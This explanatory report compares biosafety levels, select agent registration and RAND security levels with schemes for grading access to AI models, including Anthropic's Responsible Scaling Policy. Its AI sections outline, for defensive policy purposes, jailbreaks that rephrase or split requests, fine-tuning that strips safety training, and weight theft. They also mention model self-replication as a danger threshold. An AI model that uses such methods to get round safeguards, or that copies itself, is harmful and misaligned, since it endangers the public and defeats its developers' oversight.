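# Biosafety levels, security clearances and export licences as models for controlling access to AI

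## What does it mean to grade access, and what is there to grade in an AI model?

A graded-access regime limits what a person may do with something hazardous, based on how dangerous it is and how much others trust that person. Governments, laboratories and hospitals run such regimes over pathogens, military secrets, weapons technology and patient records. In each field, some people have good reason to handle the hazard. A vaccine developer needs the virus, and an analyst writing about a missile needs to see the file on it. A ban would stop that work, while open access would let anyone obtain the virus. The rules therefore sort people and hazards into grades, which determine who may handle what. During 2026, AI developers and the US government graded access to AI models in a similar way.

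The regimes differ a great deal in age, legal force and vocabulary, but the same seven parts turn up in them and make them comparable:

1. Hazard class: the grade that the thing itself carries, from harmless to catastrophic.
2. Permitted activity: what people may do with a thing of that grade, such as read it, hold it, alter it or pass it on.
3. Setting: the place and equipment in which they must do it, for instance a sealed laboratory or a computer with no internet connection.
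4. Checks on the person: what an authority finds out about someone before letting them in, and how often it looks again.
5. Stated purpose: the reason the person gives, and whether that reason has to satisfy anybody.
6. Oversight with sanctions: who watches the work, what records they keep, and what happens to a person or institution that breaks the rules.
7. Change of grade: who can move a hazard or a person up or down, on what evidence, and how fast.

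The hard cases are those in which two of these parts conflict. For example, a respected scientist may have an excellent reason for requesting something in the top hazard class, and someone must decide whether that reason counts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme for AI systems. The purpose for which a developer offers a system can move it into a stricter tier, but never into a looser one than its capability demands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, summarises a simpler scheme used by Naver, the South Korean internet company. Naver deploys and monitors low-risk systems, and does not deploy high-risk ones. The user's identity matters only for systems in between, which Naver may open to authorised users alone or hold back until it has added safety measures.

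### The depths of access

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Training sets the weights, which hold everything the model has learned. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers and users send requests to those servers. Depth of access is how much of this system a person can reach, from filtered answers at the shallowest to a copy of the weights at the deepest.

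A researcher who wants to know whether a model could help somebody grow a dangerous virus gets filtered answers from an ordinary account. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen what goes in and what comes out. She can see how the public product behaves and look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past the safeguards. But a refusal tells her little, because she cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it, and caps on the number of requests may leave her with too few answers for reliable statistics. A malicious user with the same access looks for jailbreaks too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps sometimes works, and the success rate of attacks on safeguards had been falling by early 2026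 but was still relatively high.

The developer can also reduce the safeguards by switching off the classifiers or supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. The researcher's question about the virus then gets the best answer the model can give, so she can estimate the upper limit of the danger and, by comparison with the public version, how much the safeguards reduce it. A malicious user gets the same answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dishonest evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack.

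Specialists call both of these depths black-box access, since in both the user sends requests and sees outputs but cannot look inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. The label is a little misleading for grading access because it reflects only how much of the developer's system a person can inspect, which matters a great deal for trade secrets. For someone who wants help with a weapon, the step from filtered answers to reduced safeguards may be one of the largest, but the label is the same for both.

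Fine-tuning goes further by letting the user change the model's weights. The user supplies examples, and the developer continues the model's training on them while keeping the weights on its own servers. Our researcher could fine-tune the model on virology questions to look for abilities that plain questioning had missed, which gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do than prompting does. But examples can also teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Toh and Jain recount one experiment in which researchers removed the protections from a closed model through its own fine-tuning service. In another, researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model whose weights Meta had published. A developer that runs the fine-tuning itself can at least detect such an attempt and end the user's access.

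The next level down is access to the internal activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model produces while it works on a request. A researcher who can read them can look for patterns that accompany lying, for example, and if she can also alter them, she can bring out behaviour that never appears in ordinary conversation. Access at this depth often includes the model's log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next word. With these she can estimate the chance of a rare dangerous answer directly, instead of asking the same question thousands of times. Reading activations probably gives a would-be poisoner little practical help. Altering them could help, because a technique that exposes a dangerous ability for a tester exposes it for anyone. This access also creates a risk for the developer. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which outsiders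 inferred a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities, and they warn that full access to the internals might let someone reconstruct parts of the weights.

Access to the weights is the deepest grade. Whoever has them can do everything described so far on their own machines, with nobody watching. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, keep sensitive data in her own building, and study the model without asking its maker for permission. A malicious user can remove the safeguards and share the modified model. He can also practise attacks on an open model to look for flaws that similar closed models share.

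### Why nobody can recall the weights

Copying a file leaves the original in place and produces an identical one. Once a developer has published a model's weights, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the file down. This stops many casual users, but it does not remove copies already on private disks or prevent someone from uploading the file elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix a flaw in those copies, because it cannot make their holders install an update. The damage crosses borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a shared international concern.

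A second, less obvious loss concerns safety testing. A developer tests one particular model before release, but other people then fine-tune it, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to software tools, and nobody has to repeat the tests on the result. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of the original is therefore of little use for judging the modified versions. But publishing a model also lets groups that could never afford to train a large one adapt it to a neglected language or a medical task, and it lets many more people look for faults. Where a model is too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk.

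A developer that hosts its model can still control access after granting it. It can log requests, limit their number, block a user, tighten a filter for everyone overnight, or retire the model. These measures affect only future use, so closing an account does not take back a dangerous technique that the model has already explained. A patient user can also collect a hosted model's answers and train a new model on them, which is one reason developers cap the number of requests. Even with these limits, a developer has far more control over a hosted model than anyone has over a downloaded file.

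Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model but withholds the information needed to copy or modify it. Shevlane (2022) proposed this approach in *Structured access*, with rules about who may use the model and for what purpose. The early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which approved users could reach only through OpenAI's own interface.

An outside researcher can study a model in depth without having a copy of it. In one arrangement in Shevlane, the researcher sends the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer runs it and returns the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls the general case "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but never gets a copy of the parameters. People often conflate how deeply somebody can study a model with whether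 they get a copy, but a regime could grade the two separately and be generous with the first and strict with the second. The separation is never perfect, because a determined person might reconstruct something of the model from the results.

### Accident, misuse and theft

Regimes also differ in what they are meant to prevent. Laboratory practice has the clearest terms for this difference. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) uses "biosafety" for preventing unintentional exposure and release, and "biosecurity" for protecting against unauthorised access, theft, misuse and deliberate release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws much the same distinction. However, some countries say "biosecurity" where others say "biosafety", according to UNC's *Biological Safety Manual*, the university's handbook for its own laboratories.

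For access to AI models, it helps to split biosecurity again, into deliberate misuse by approved people and theft by outsiders, because the two call for different defences. Accidents are a third danger. A sealed room and good training guard against accidents but do little about a trained technician with a grudge, who knows the procedures and has a key. Background checks and supervision by a second person are meant to prevent misuse by insiders, but they won't stop a burglar. A regime with an excellent record against one of these dangers may have no record against another, so it makes sense to ask which danger a borrowed rule was designed to prevent.

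All three have counterparts in AI. An honest evaluator may carelessly store her fine-tuning data, or her list of tricks that got past the filters, and so let someone with worse intentions get hold of them. An AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, may do damage that nobody asked for. Developers guard against that with sandboxing, which limits what the agent can access and is the closest software equivalent of a sealed laboratory.

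A dishonest evaluator who misuses a helpful-only model has permission to access it. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by outside evaluators are unlikely, and that developers can probably manage the security risks with safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, audit trails and personnel screening. Employees have permission too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams, so many employees have access to the weights, and it recommends giving access only to those who need it and only for as long as they need it. An employee who copies and sells the weights counts here as an insider misusing permitted access, even though the result is the same as if an outsider had stolen them.

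*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an outsider who stole a closed model's weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version at scale. The consequences would resemble those of publishing the weights, except that the developer would have had no chance to prepare, and closed models are on average more capable than open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but judged that existing security might not hold against the most sophisticated attackers.

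By mid-2026, the terms of access to the most capable AI models already depended on who the user was. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes company programmes for cybersecurity specialists, an executive order that provided for a voluntary US government preview of some models before anyone else saw them, and a directive that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The threshold for the government preview was classified, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Independent evaluators, who test whether models are safe, had no agreed standard for how much access was enough. Some security researchers whom companies had given access said they understood little about what kind of access they had.

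## How do biosafety levels match containment to danger, and what did AI developers borrow from them?

A biosafety level (BSL) is one of four sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features. A laboratory picks the set that will contain its planned work. The standard description is in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). The manual first appeared in 1984, and more than 200 specialists contributed to the current edition. The separate NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, roughly what most people call genetic engineering.

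### Risk groups and levels

Biosafety specialists grade the organism and the containment separately. The organism's grade, called its risk group, depends on what it does to a healthy adult. According to the University of Oregon's *Safety Considerations*, a training summary of the NIH Guidelines, Risk Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease, though a treatment or vaccine may exist. There is usually no treatment or vaccine for Risk Group 4 organisms, which include Ebola virus.

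The NIH Guidelines include a catalogue that sorts known organisms into these groups, so a laboratory can usually look up an organism's group. A new virus will not be listed. NIH (2013) warns that an unlisted organism does not fall into Risk Group 1 by default, and that the laboratory must judge it by its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed organisms.

A biosafety level describes the containment, and each level adds measures to those of the levels below it. Many of the added measures deal with aerosols, the fine airborne droplets that ordinary tasks such as pipetting or spinning a tube can produce without anyone noticing. The main piece of equipment is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it.

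| Level | Typical organisms | Added practices | Added equipment | Added building features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless to healthy adults | Hand-washing, no food or drink, regular cleaning of surfaces | Coats and gloves | A door, a sink and benches that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazards, such as *Salmonella* | Limited entry during work, training on the particular organism, warning signs | Safety cabinet for tasks that splash or create aerosols | Self-closing doors, an eyewash, a means of sterilising waste |
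| BSL-3 | Causes of serious disease through inhalation, such as tuberculosis | Medical monitoring of staff, stricter control of entry | Safety cabinet for all open work, respirators where necessary | Two sets of doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Causes of deadly disease with no reliable treatment, such as Ebola | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Sealed glove-box cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone, filtered air in and out, treatment of liquid waste |

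An organism's risk group number often matches its biosafety level, but it doesn't have to, because the level also depends on what people do with the organism. For example, under CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens*, which applied earlier in the pandemic, a hospital laboratory could do routine diagnostic work on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, at BSL-2. This included running samples through automated analysers and examining smears that staff had already fixed with chemicals. Growing the virus required BSL-3, because a culture multiplies live virus, while many diagnostic steps use samples in which little or none survives.

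In an intermediate case, laboratories that concentrated virus from sewage to track outbreaks could use a BSL-2 room, provided that air flowed through it in one direction and staff took BSL-3 precautions, including respiratory protection. A laboratory can therefore combine the building features of one level with the practices of another.

CDC used to set different minimum levels for testing for the virus and for growing it. Since a revision in December 2024, its *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) has recommended BSL-2 as the minimum for both. By then, five years of vaccination and infection had probably made an accident less dangerous to the public. The agency tells laboratories not to apply the lower level to other coronaviruses, and to consider extra precautions for genetic modification, tasks that generate aerosols and volumes of ten litres or more.

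### Who assesses the risk, and who approves the work

The manual's core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means the laboratory assesses a particular plan of work. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, from ABSA, the biosafety profession's association, describes a six-step process that the laboratory keeps repeating.

A virologist who wants to grow a genetically modified coronavirus assesses the risk in six steps. First she considers how the organism spreads, how little of it can infect someone, how ill it makes people, and whether a vaccine exists. Next she looks for hazards in her procedures, such as needles, high concentrations or a centrifuge that might throw out aerosols. Based on both, she chooses a provisional biosafety level and adds any precautions that the standard set lacks. Before starting work, she takes the plan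 to a biosafety professional and the institution's review committee, then checks that her staff can do the procedures properly and that the equipment works. Finally, she revisits the assessment regularly, and whenever the organism, the procedure or the staff change.

The committee, called an Institutional Biosafety Committee, needs at least five members under the NIH Guidelines, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution. The University of Alabama's *Project Registration*, for example, says that nobody at the university may begin work with biological material until the committee has approved it. The committee asks for a laboratory inspection from the past year, a risk assessment from the biosafety officer, and proof that everyone on the project has finished their safety training.

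A small number of experiments need approval from NIH as well as the local committee before work starts. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists the categories, which include deliberately transferring drug resistance to a microbe when that could leave doctors without a treatment. The guide also tells researchers who are unsure of their category to register the experiment anyway.

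### How far the rules bind

The manual is not binding by itself. Its foreword describes it as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", while acknowledging that some people use it as one. A university can make it compulsory for its staff, and a funder can make following it a condition of a grant. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a set of slides by Potts, an NIH biosafety manager, describes the manual's contents as performance-based guidelines, which set out the result a laboratory should achieve and leave it some choice about how to achieve it.

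The NIH Guidelines have more force. The University of Oregon guide explains that every institution receiving NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids must comply or risk losing its funding. A private company funded solely by investors has no such duty. Other laws may apply to it, such as workplace safety rules and the law on the most dangerous pathogens, but no general US statute requires every laboratory to follow the biosafety levels.

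Federal policy on the riskiest experiments has been changing. CDC's SARS-CoV-2 guidance, last updated in March 2025, refers laboratories to a federal policy on enhanced pathogens that could threaten public health or national security. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, and told officials to revise or replace that policy. The order dealt with which experiments the government should fund, and the four levels and the local committees stayed in place.

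### What the levels leave out

Biosafety levels protect workers and their surroundings from accidents. From BSL-2 upward, laboratories restrict entry and train the people they admit, but the levels themselves do not require background checks. In the United States, the separate law mentioned above requires vetting for people who hold the most dangerous pathogens.

Even for accidents, it is hard to measure how well biosafety levels work. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In Singapore, a student working on West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. In Beijing, two researchers fell ill and the infection spread beyond the laboratory, infecting nine people in all and killing one. Investigators suspected that the source was a batch of virus that staff had used outside the high-containment area because they believed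 it was inactivated. If so, the walls and airflow of the BSL-3 laboratory could not have helped, because staff had already wrongly judged the material safe to take out.

These case investigations show how containment fails, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require a full count of infections and of the people or hours at risk, and many mild infections are never reported. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of laboratories with and without the levels, either. Sealed rooms and safety cabinets have a clear physical reason to work, and most specialists accept that they do, but nobody can reliably estimate how many accidents the whole system prevents.

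### AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for its own models. The policy addressed catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels.

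ASL-1 was for models, such as a chess program, that obviously posed no catastrophic risk. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2. Models at that level might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would test for those signs with a list of tasks and a pass mark of 50%.

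Each level required containment measures for storing the model's weights and deployment measures for letting people use the model. At ASL-3, security had to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could steal the weights, and expensive for a state to do so. The model could be released only if experts attacked its safeguards and failed to get help from it in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became dangerous faster than it could put these measures in place.

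Anthropic acknowledged one large difference from biosafety, which was that the highest biosafety levels contain pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had yet built. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model. A model, like a virus, could move down a level, for instance if defences against biological attack improved. But Anthropic ruled out competitors' release of equally dangerous models as a reason to lower a level, since every company could then use the others as an excuse.

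In Anthropic's 2023 policy, "ASL-3" meant a set of safeguards, but people also used it for the model that needed them. Biosafety has separate terms for these, classifying organisms by risk group and containment by biosafety level. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version made a similar distinction, using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and keeping "ASL" for the safeguards. It also let the safeguards vary with the users. A model for the general public had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, but for internal use or sufficiently trusted users Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring. This brought the policy closer to biosafety practice, which considers the organism and the procedure together.

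A single scale of levels proved harder to keep. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups. A model may be very good at virology and poor at acting on its own. A risk group largely avoids this problem because it deals with one kind of harm, disease in a healthy adult. Two months later Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that for biological weapons a jailbreak available to many users was the more likely danger. This left ASL-3 with a gap similar to the one in the biosafety levels, though Anthropic left it deliberately.

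### RAND's security levels

ASL-3 described only in general terms the thieves that a developer should be able to stop. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues offered a more detailed scale. They identified 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, and defined five security levels. The talk *Security*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, summarises three of them. A system at SL1 can resist amateurs, one at SL3 criminal syndicates or insiders, and one at SL5 a state that has made the developer a priority target. SL4, which comes up often in company policies, is meant to resist more routine operations by the most capable states.

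The RAND scale is numbered like the biosafety levels, but it grades the attacker. A biosafety level is based on the harm an organism could do, so someone who knows the organism and the procedure can work out the containment needed. A developer can't tell from the RAND scale alone which models need SL3. It must judge separately how dangerous a model would be if stolen, and the AI Safety Levels provided a way to make that judgement. The RAND scale is also about theft, against which biosafety levels were never the main defence.

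RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since extended the approach with five more levels for protecting the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. RAND describes this newer framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Another group has begun turning the top level for weights into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

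### What version 3 kept and dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in place and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors did. It also kept a table of dangerous capabilities, which range from helping people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons to automating the work of whole research teams. Anthropic still uses the term "ASL" for the safeguards on current models. For future models, it gave up fixed lists of controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe.

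The largest change was to the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that competitors have contained the risk. Security at about SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry.

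In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the older policy already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They were negative about the new version at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. They still worry that without the pause commitment the company is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund fear that some will copy the weaker commitments and skip the reports.

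### What the developers left behind

Anthropic borrowed two ideas from biosafety: deciding in advance which safeguards each danger requires, and making the safeguards stricter as the danger grows. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy loosened both but kept them. Anthropic did not adopt three other parts of the biosafety system.

University laboratories follow biosafety rules written by outside bodies, and they cannot amend the manual or the NIH Guidelines when these become inconvenient. Anthropic can amend its own policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid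 rushed tests. That is a sensible reason, but a laboratory that missed an NIH deadline would have had to persuade NIH to extend it.

A virologist can look up most organisms in a catalogue and find their agreed risk group. No such catalogue exists for new AI models, so developers have to work out a model's hazard class by testing it, and those tests are much less certain than decades of experience with a disease.

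The third is the local committee. An Institutional Biosafety Committee can refuse permission before an experiment begins, though it is not fully independent, since most of its members may work for the institution. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is the external review of Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the Trust can request a review and approves the reviewers, who may publish their criticism. The company asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. They can disagree with the company's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but they cannot stop a release, and the public models in the report are already in use by the time they read it.

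## How does select agent registration decide who may hold a dangerous pathogen?

A biosafety level sets how a laboratory must work with an organism, but not who may have it. US law separately restricts who may have the most dangerous pathogens and toxins by listing them as select agents, which only registered institutions and individually approved people may hold. The list includes Ebola virus, the toxin ricin, and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The rules apply to private companies as well as universities, and rest on a law Congress passed in 2002, the year after someone posted anthrax spores to senators and journalists.

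CDC and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. CDC covers threats to people, and APHIS covers threats to livestock and crops. Both agencies oversee agents that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Select Agents and Toxins* covers human pathogens, and two separate parts titled *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* cover the rest, one for animal diseases and one for plant diseases.

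### From application to first experiment

A university that has never held a select agent must register before one of its microbiologists can test new antibiotics against the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*. Its application lists the rooms, agents and people, and describes the work. Inspectors normally visit before the agencies issue a certificate, which lasts at most three years and covers one site, particular agents and particular activities. If the microbiologist later wants to add another pathogen, use a different room or change her experiments, the university must apply for an amendment and wait for approval. According to the 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, the program approved 960 amendments that year, 551 of which changed the description of work.

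Her purpose therefore limits what she may do, but she doesn't have to prove that the research is worth the risk. The main exception is a short list of restricted experiments, which need separate approval. If she wanted to breed plague bacteria that resist a useful antibiotic, for example, she would have to apply to the health secretary with her scientific reasons. In 2024 the agencies received and approved two requests, both to produce botulinum toxin by genetic engineering.

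Registration can take years. In 2024 the agencies had 15 new applications to consider, 12 of them left over from earlier years. They approved seven, including one submitted in 2019. Some delays may occur because applicants are still building their laboratories.

The university must also appoint a responsible official with the authority to enforce the rules. The official must be physically present at the site, inspect every registered room at least once a year, and report accidents and losses. If the official leaves, work can continue only under a replacement the government has already approved.

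Next, the microbiologist needs her own approval. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records for anything that makes her a "restricted person" under federal law. The restricted categories include:

- people with a conviction, or facing an indictment, for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the United States unlawfully
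- citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
- people whom a court has found mentally incompetent or committed to an institution
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces.

The agencies may also refuse someone whom the police or intelligence services reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years. An approved person can ask for it to count at another registered institution for a set period, for example to visit a collaborator without a second FBI check.

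Under the rules, anyone who could get hold of a select agent has access to it, even if they never touch it. If there is any chance that a cleaner or repair technician without approval could reach the agent, they can enter only with an approved escort who stays throughout.

### The extra checks for Tier 1

The plague bacterium is in Tier 1, which covers the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and of mass casualties or severe economic damage. Smallpox virus is also in Tier 1 but has additional rules. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) introduced the tiers. An executive order, reproduced by the trade-law site CustomsMobile, had called for security that matched the risk while limiting the harm to legitimate research.

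| | Any select agent | Added for Tier 1 | Added for smallpox virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | FBI records check at least every three years | Suitability assessment before access, continued monitoring, health programme | Top Secret clearance for unescorted access |
| Place | Locked storage, away from public areas | Three barriers, an intrusion alarm, and a response within 15 minutes or barriers that hold until help arrives | A fourth barrier, a perimeter fence, cameras and guards on site |
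| Out of hours | No special rule | Entry only for people with specific approval | Staff notify security when they enter and leave |

The FBI's records check can find a conviction, but not a researcher who has become erratic or has started to threaten colleagues. Bruce Ivins, the army microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 letters, had authorised access to anthrax. Tier 1 institutions must therefore assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards. Staff have to report problems in themselves and in one another, and attend a yearly briefing on insider threats. The regulations leave the details to the institution, so two universities could judge the same person differently.

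### Getting the bacterium and keeping track of it

Before the microbiologist can get plague bacteria from another laboratory, the agencies must approve that particular transfer, and both institutions must normally be registered for plague. The approval expires after 30 days, or immediately if the facts it was based on change. The university must confirm receipt within two business days and report the package if it is more than 48 hours late. The agencies approved 231 transfers in 2024, and laboratories later cancelled 47 of them.

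Once the sample has arrived and the researcher has completed her training, she can start work. The laboratory logs everyone who enters. For each agent in long-term storage, it records the strain, the number of containers, their source and current location, and who moved them and why. For toxins, it must also record how much remains by weight or volume.

The inventory reveals a missing vial more reliably than it reveals theft by a dishonest scientist. Bacteria multiply, so someone could remove a trace and grow it elsewhere without changing the number of vials. The regime depends mostly on vetting, supervision and colleagues who notice something wrong to guard against that kind of theft.

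Inspectors can arrive without warning and copy any relevant record. They made 196 inspections in 2024. A university with systematic faults may agree to a supervised plan to correct them. In worse cases the agencies can suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who can seek fines. They pass possible crimes to the FBI and can order all work to stop immediately. In 2024 they did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but they started one correction plan and referred one institution to investigators over its inventory and records. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

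### How many people pass, and how much goes missing

At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people had approval. Slightly more than half of the institutions, 119, could hold Tier 1 agents. That year the agencies granted 4,210 approvals and the FBI identified 18 people as restricted, or about 230 approvals for each refusal. Of the 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one fell under the mental health category. Four people appealed, and all of them lost.

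With only 18 refusals, it is hard to tell how well the FBI check works. People who expect to fail may never apply, and universities have often screened their staff already. None of the refusals was based on a link to terrorism. The check probably keeps out some people who should not hold plague bacteria, but it is unlikely to catch a would-be attacker with a clean record.

In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. Laboratories also reported 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. The program counts anything from a needle injury to a spill outside a safety cabinet as a release.

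Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases. Hospitals and other diagnostic laboratories may handle a select agent in a patient's sample before anybody knows what it is. The rules allow for this, but once such a laboratory identifies the agent, it must report it and usually has seven days to destroy it or send it to a registered institution. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories, where vetting could not have protected them because nobody knew the samples contained a select agent.

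The programme reports that since 2003 select agent work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public. That is a good record, but it comes from the regulator and depends largely on laboratories reporting their own accidents.

### How a pathogen joins or leaves the list

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to list agents that could pose a severe threat to public health. The secretary must consider how badly an agent harms people, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist, and may add other criteria. CDC also considers how easily someone could produce or genetically alter the agent, how long it survives in the air, and how hard it would be to clean up. The law requires a review of the list at least every two years.

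The latest revision of the select agent list took effect in January 2025. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and can cause brucellosis, a disease with a long fever, in people. Brucellosis rarely kills or spreads between people, and antibiotics work against it. Researchers had also complained that the rules discouraged people from entering the field and slowed work on vaccines and tests. The agriculture department removed the same three species in its own notice, along with African horse sickness virus and a mould that attacks maize (Federal Register, 2024). APHIS (2024) expected the change to speed up research on vaccines and diagnostics.

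When CDC first asked in March 2020 about removing *Brucella* species from the select agent list, 325 of 335 comments supported delisting at least one of them, and only two opposed it. An advisory committee met seven times that year, but CDC did not propose the removal until January 2024, and the species left the list almost five years after the first request for comments. During that time laboratories had to follow security rules that the agency eventually decided were unnecessary, a small part of the burden that access controls place on science. *Brucella* is still hazardous, and CDC still refers laboratories to the BSL-3 recommendations for it.

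The same revision moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1. CDC had also proposed moving the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1, but kept them there in the final rule.

The agencies can also exempt a weakened strain while the normal organism stays on the list. A laboratory applies with evidence that the strain no longer poses a severe threat. If the application succeeds, the exemption applies to everyone, but it doesn't cover any version that someone has made more dangerous again. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024) gives the example of a vaccine strain of Junín virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. CDC confirmed that certain mutations made the strain more virulent, so versions with those mutations are select agents.

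Small amounts of toxin are also exempt from most of the rules. A principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin under this exemption. The 2024 revision doubled the limit for one group of cone snail toxins, from 100 to 200 milligrams. The supplier must still record who the buyer is and why they legitimately need the toxin. Toxins cannot reproduce, so limiting the amount also limits the harm. Living agents have no such allowance because a few cells can grow into any quantity.

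### Live anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground

The rules also exempt select agents that a laboratory has killed. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax bacteria from a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah. Dugway produced anthrax spores, treated them with gamma radiation to kill them, and sent them to other laboratories for work such as developing detection equipment. Recipients did not need registration or FBI checks because everyone believed the spores were dead.

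Dugway had been sending out live spores for more than a decade. A Defense Department review in July 2015 found that 86 laboratories in 20 US states, Washington DC and seven other countries had received them. The total rose to nearly 200 as investigators traced samples that recipients had passed on. Nobody fell ill, though more than twenty people took antibiotics as a precaution.

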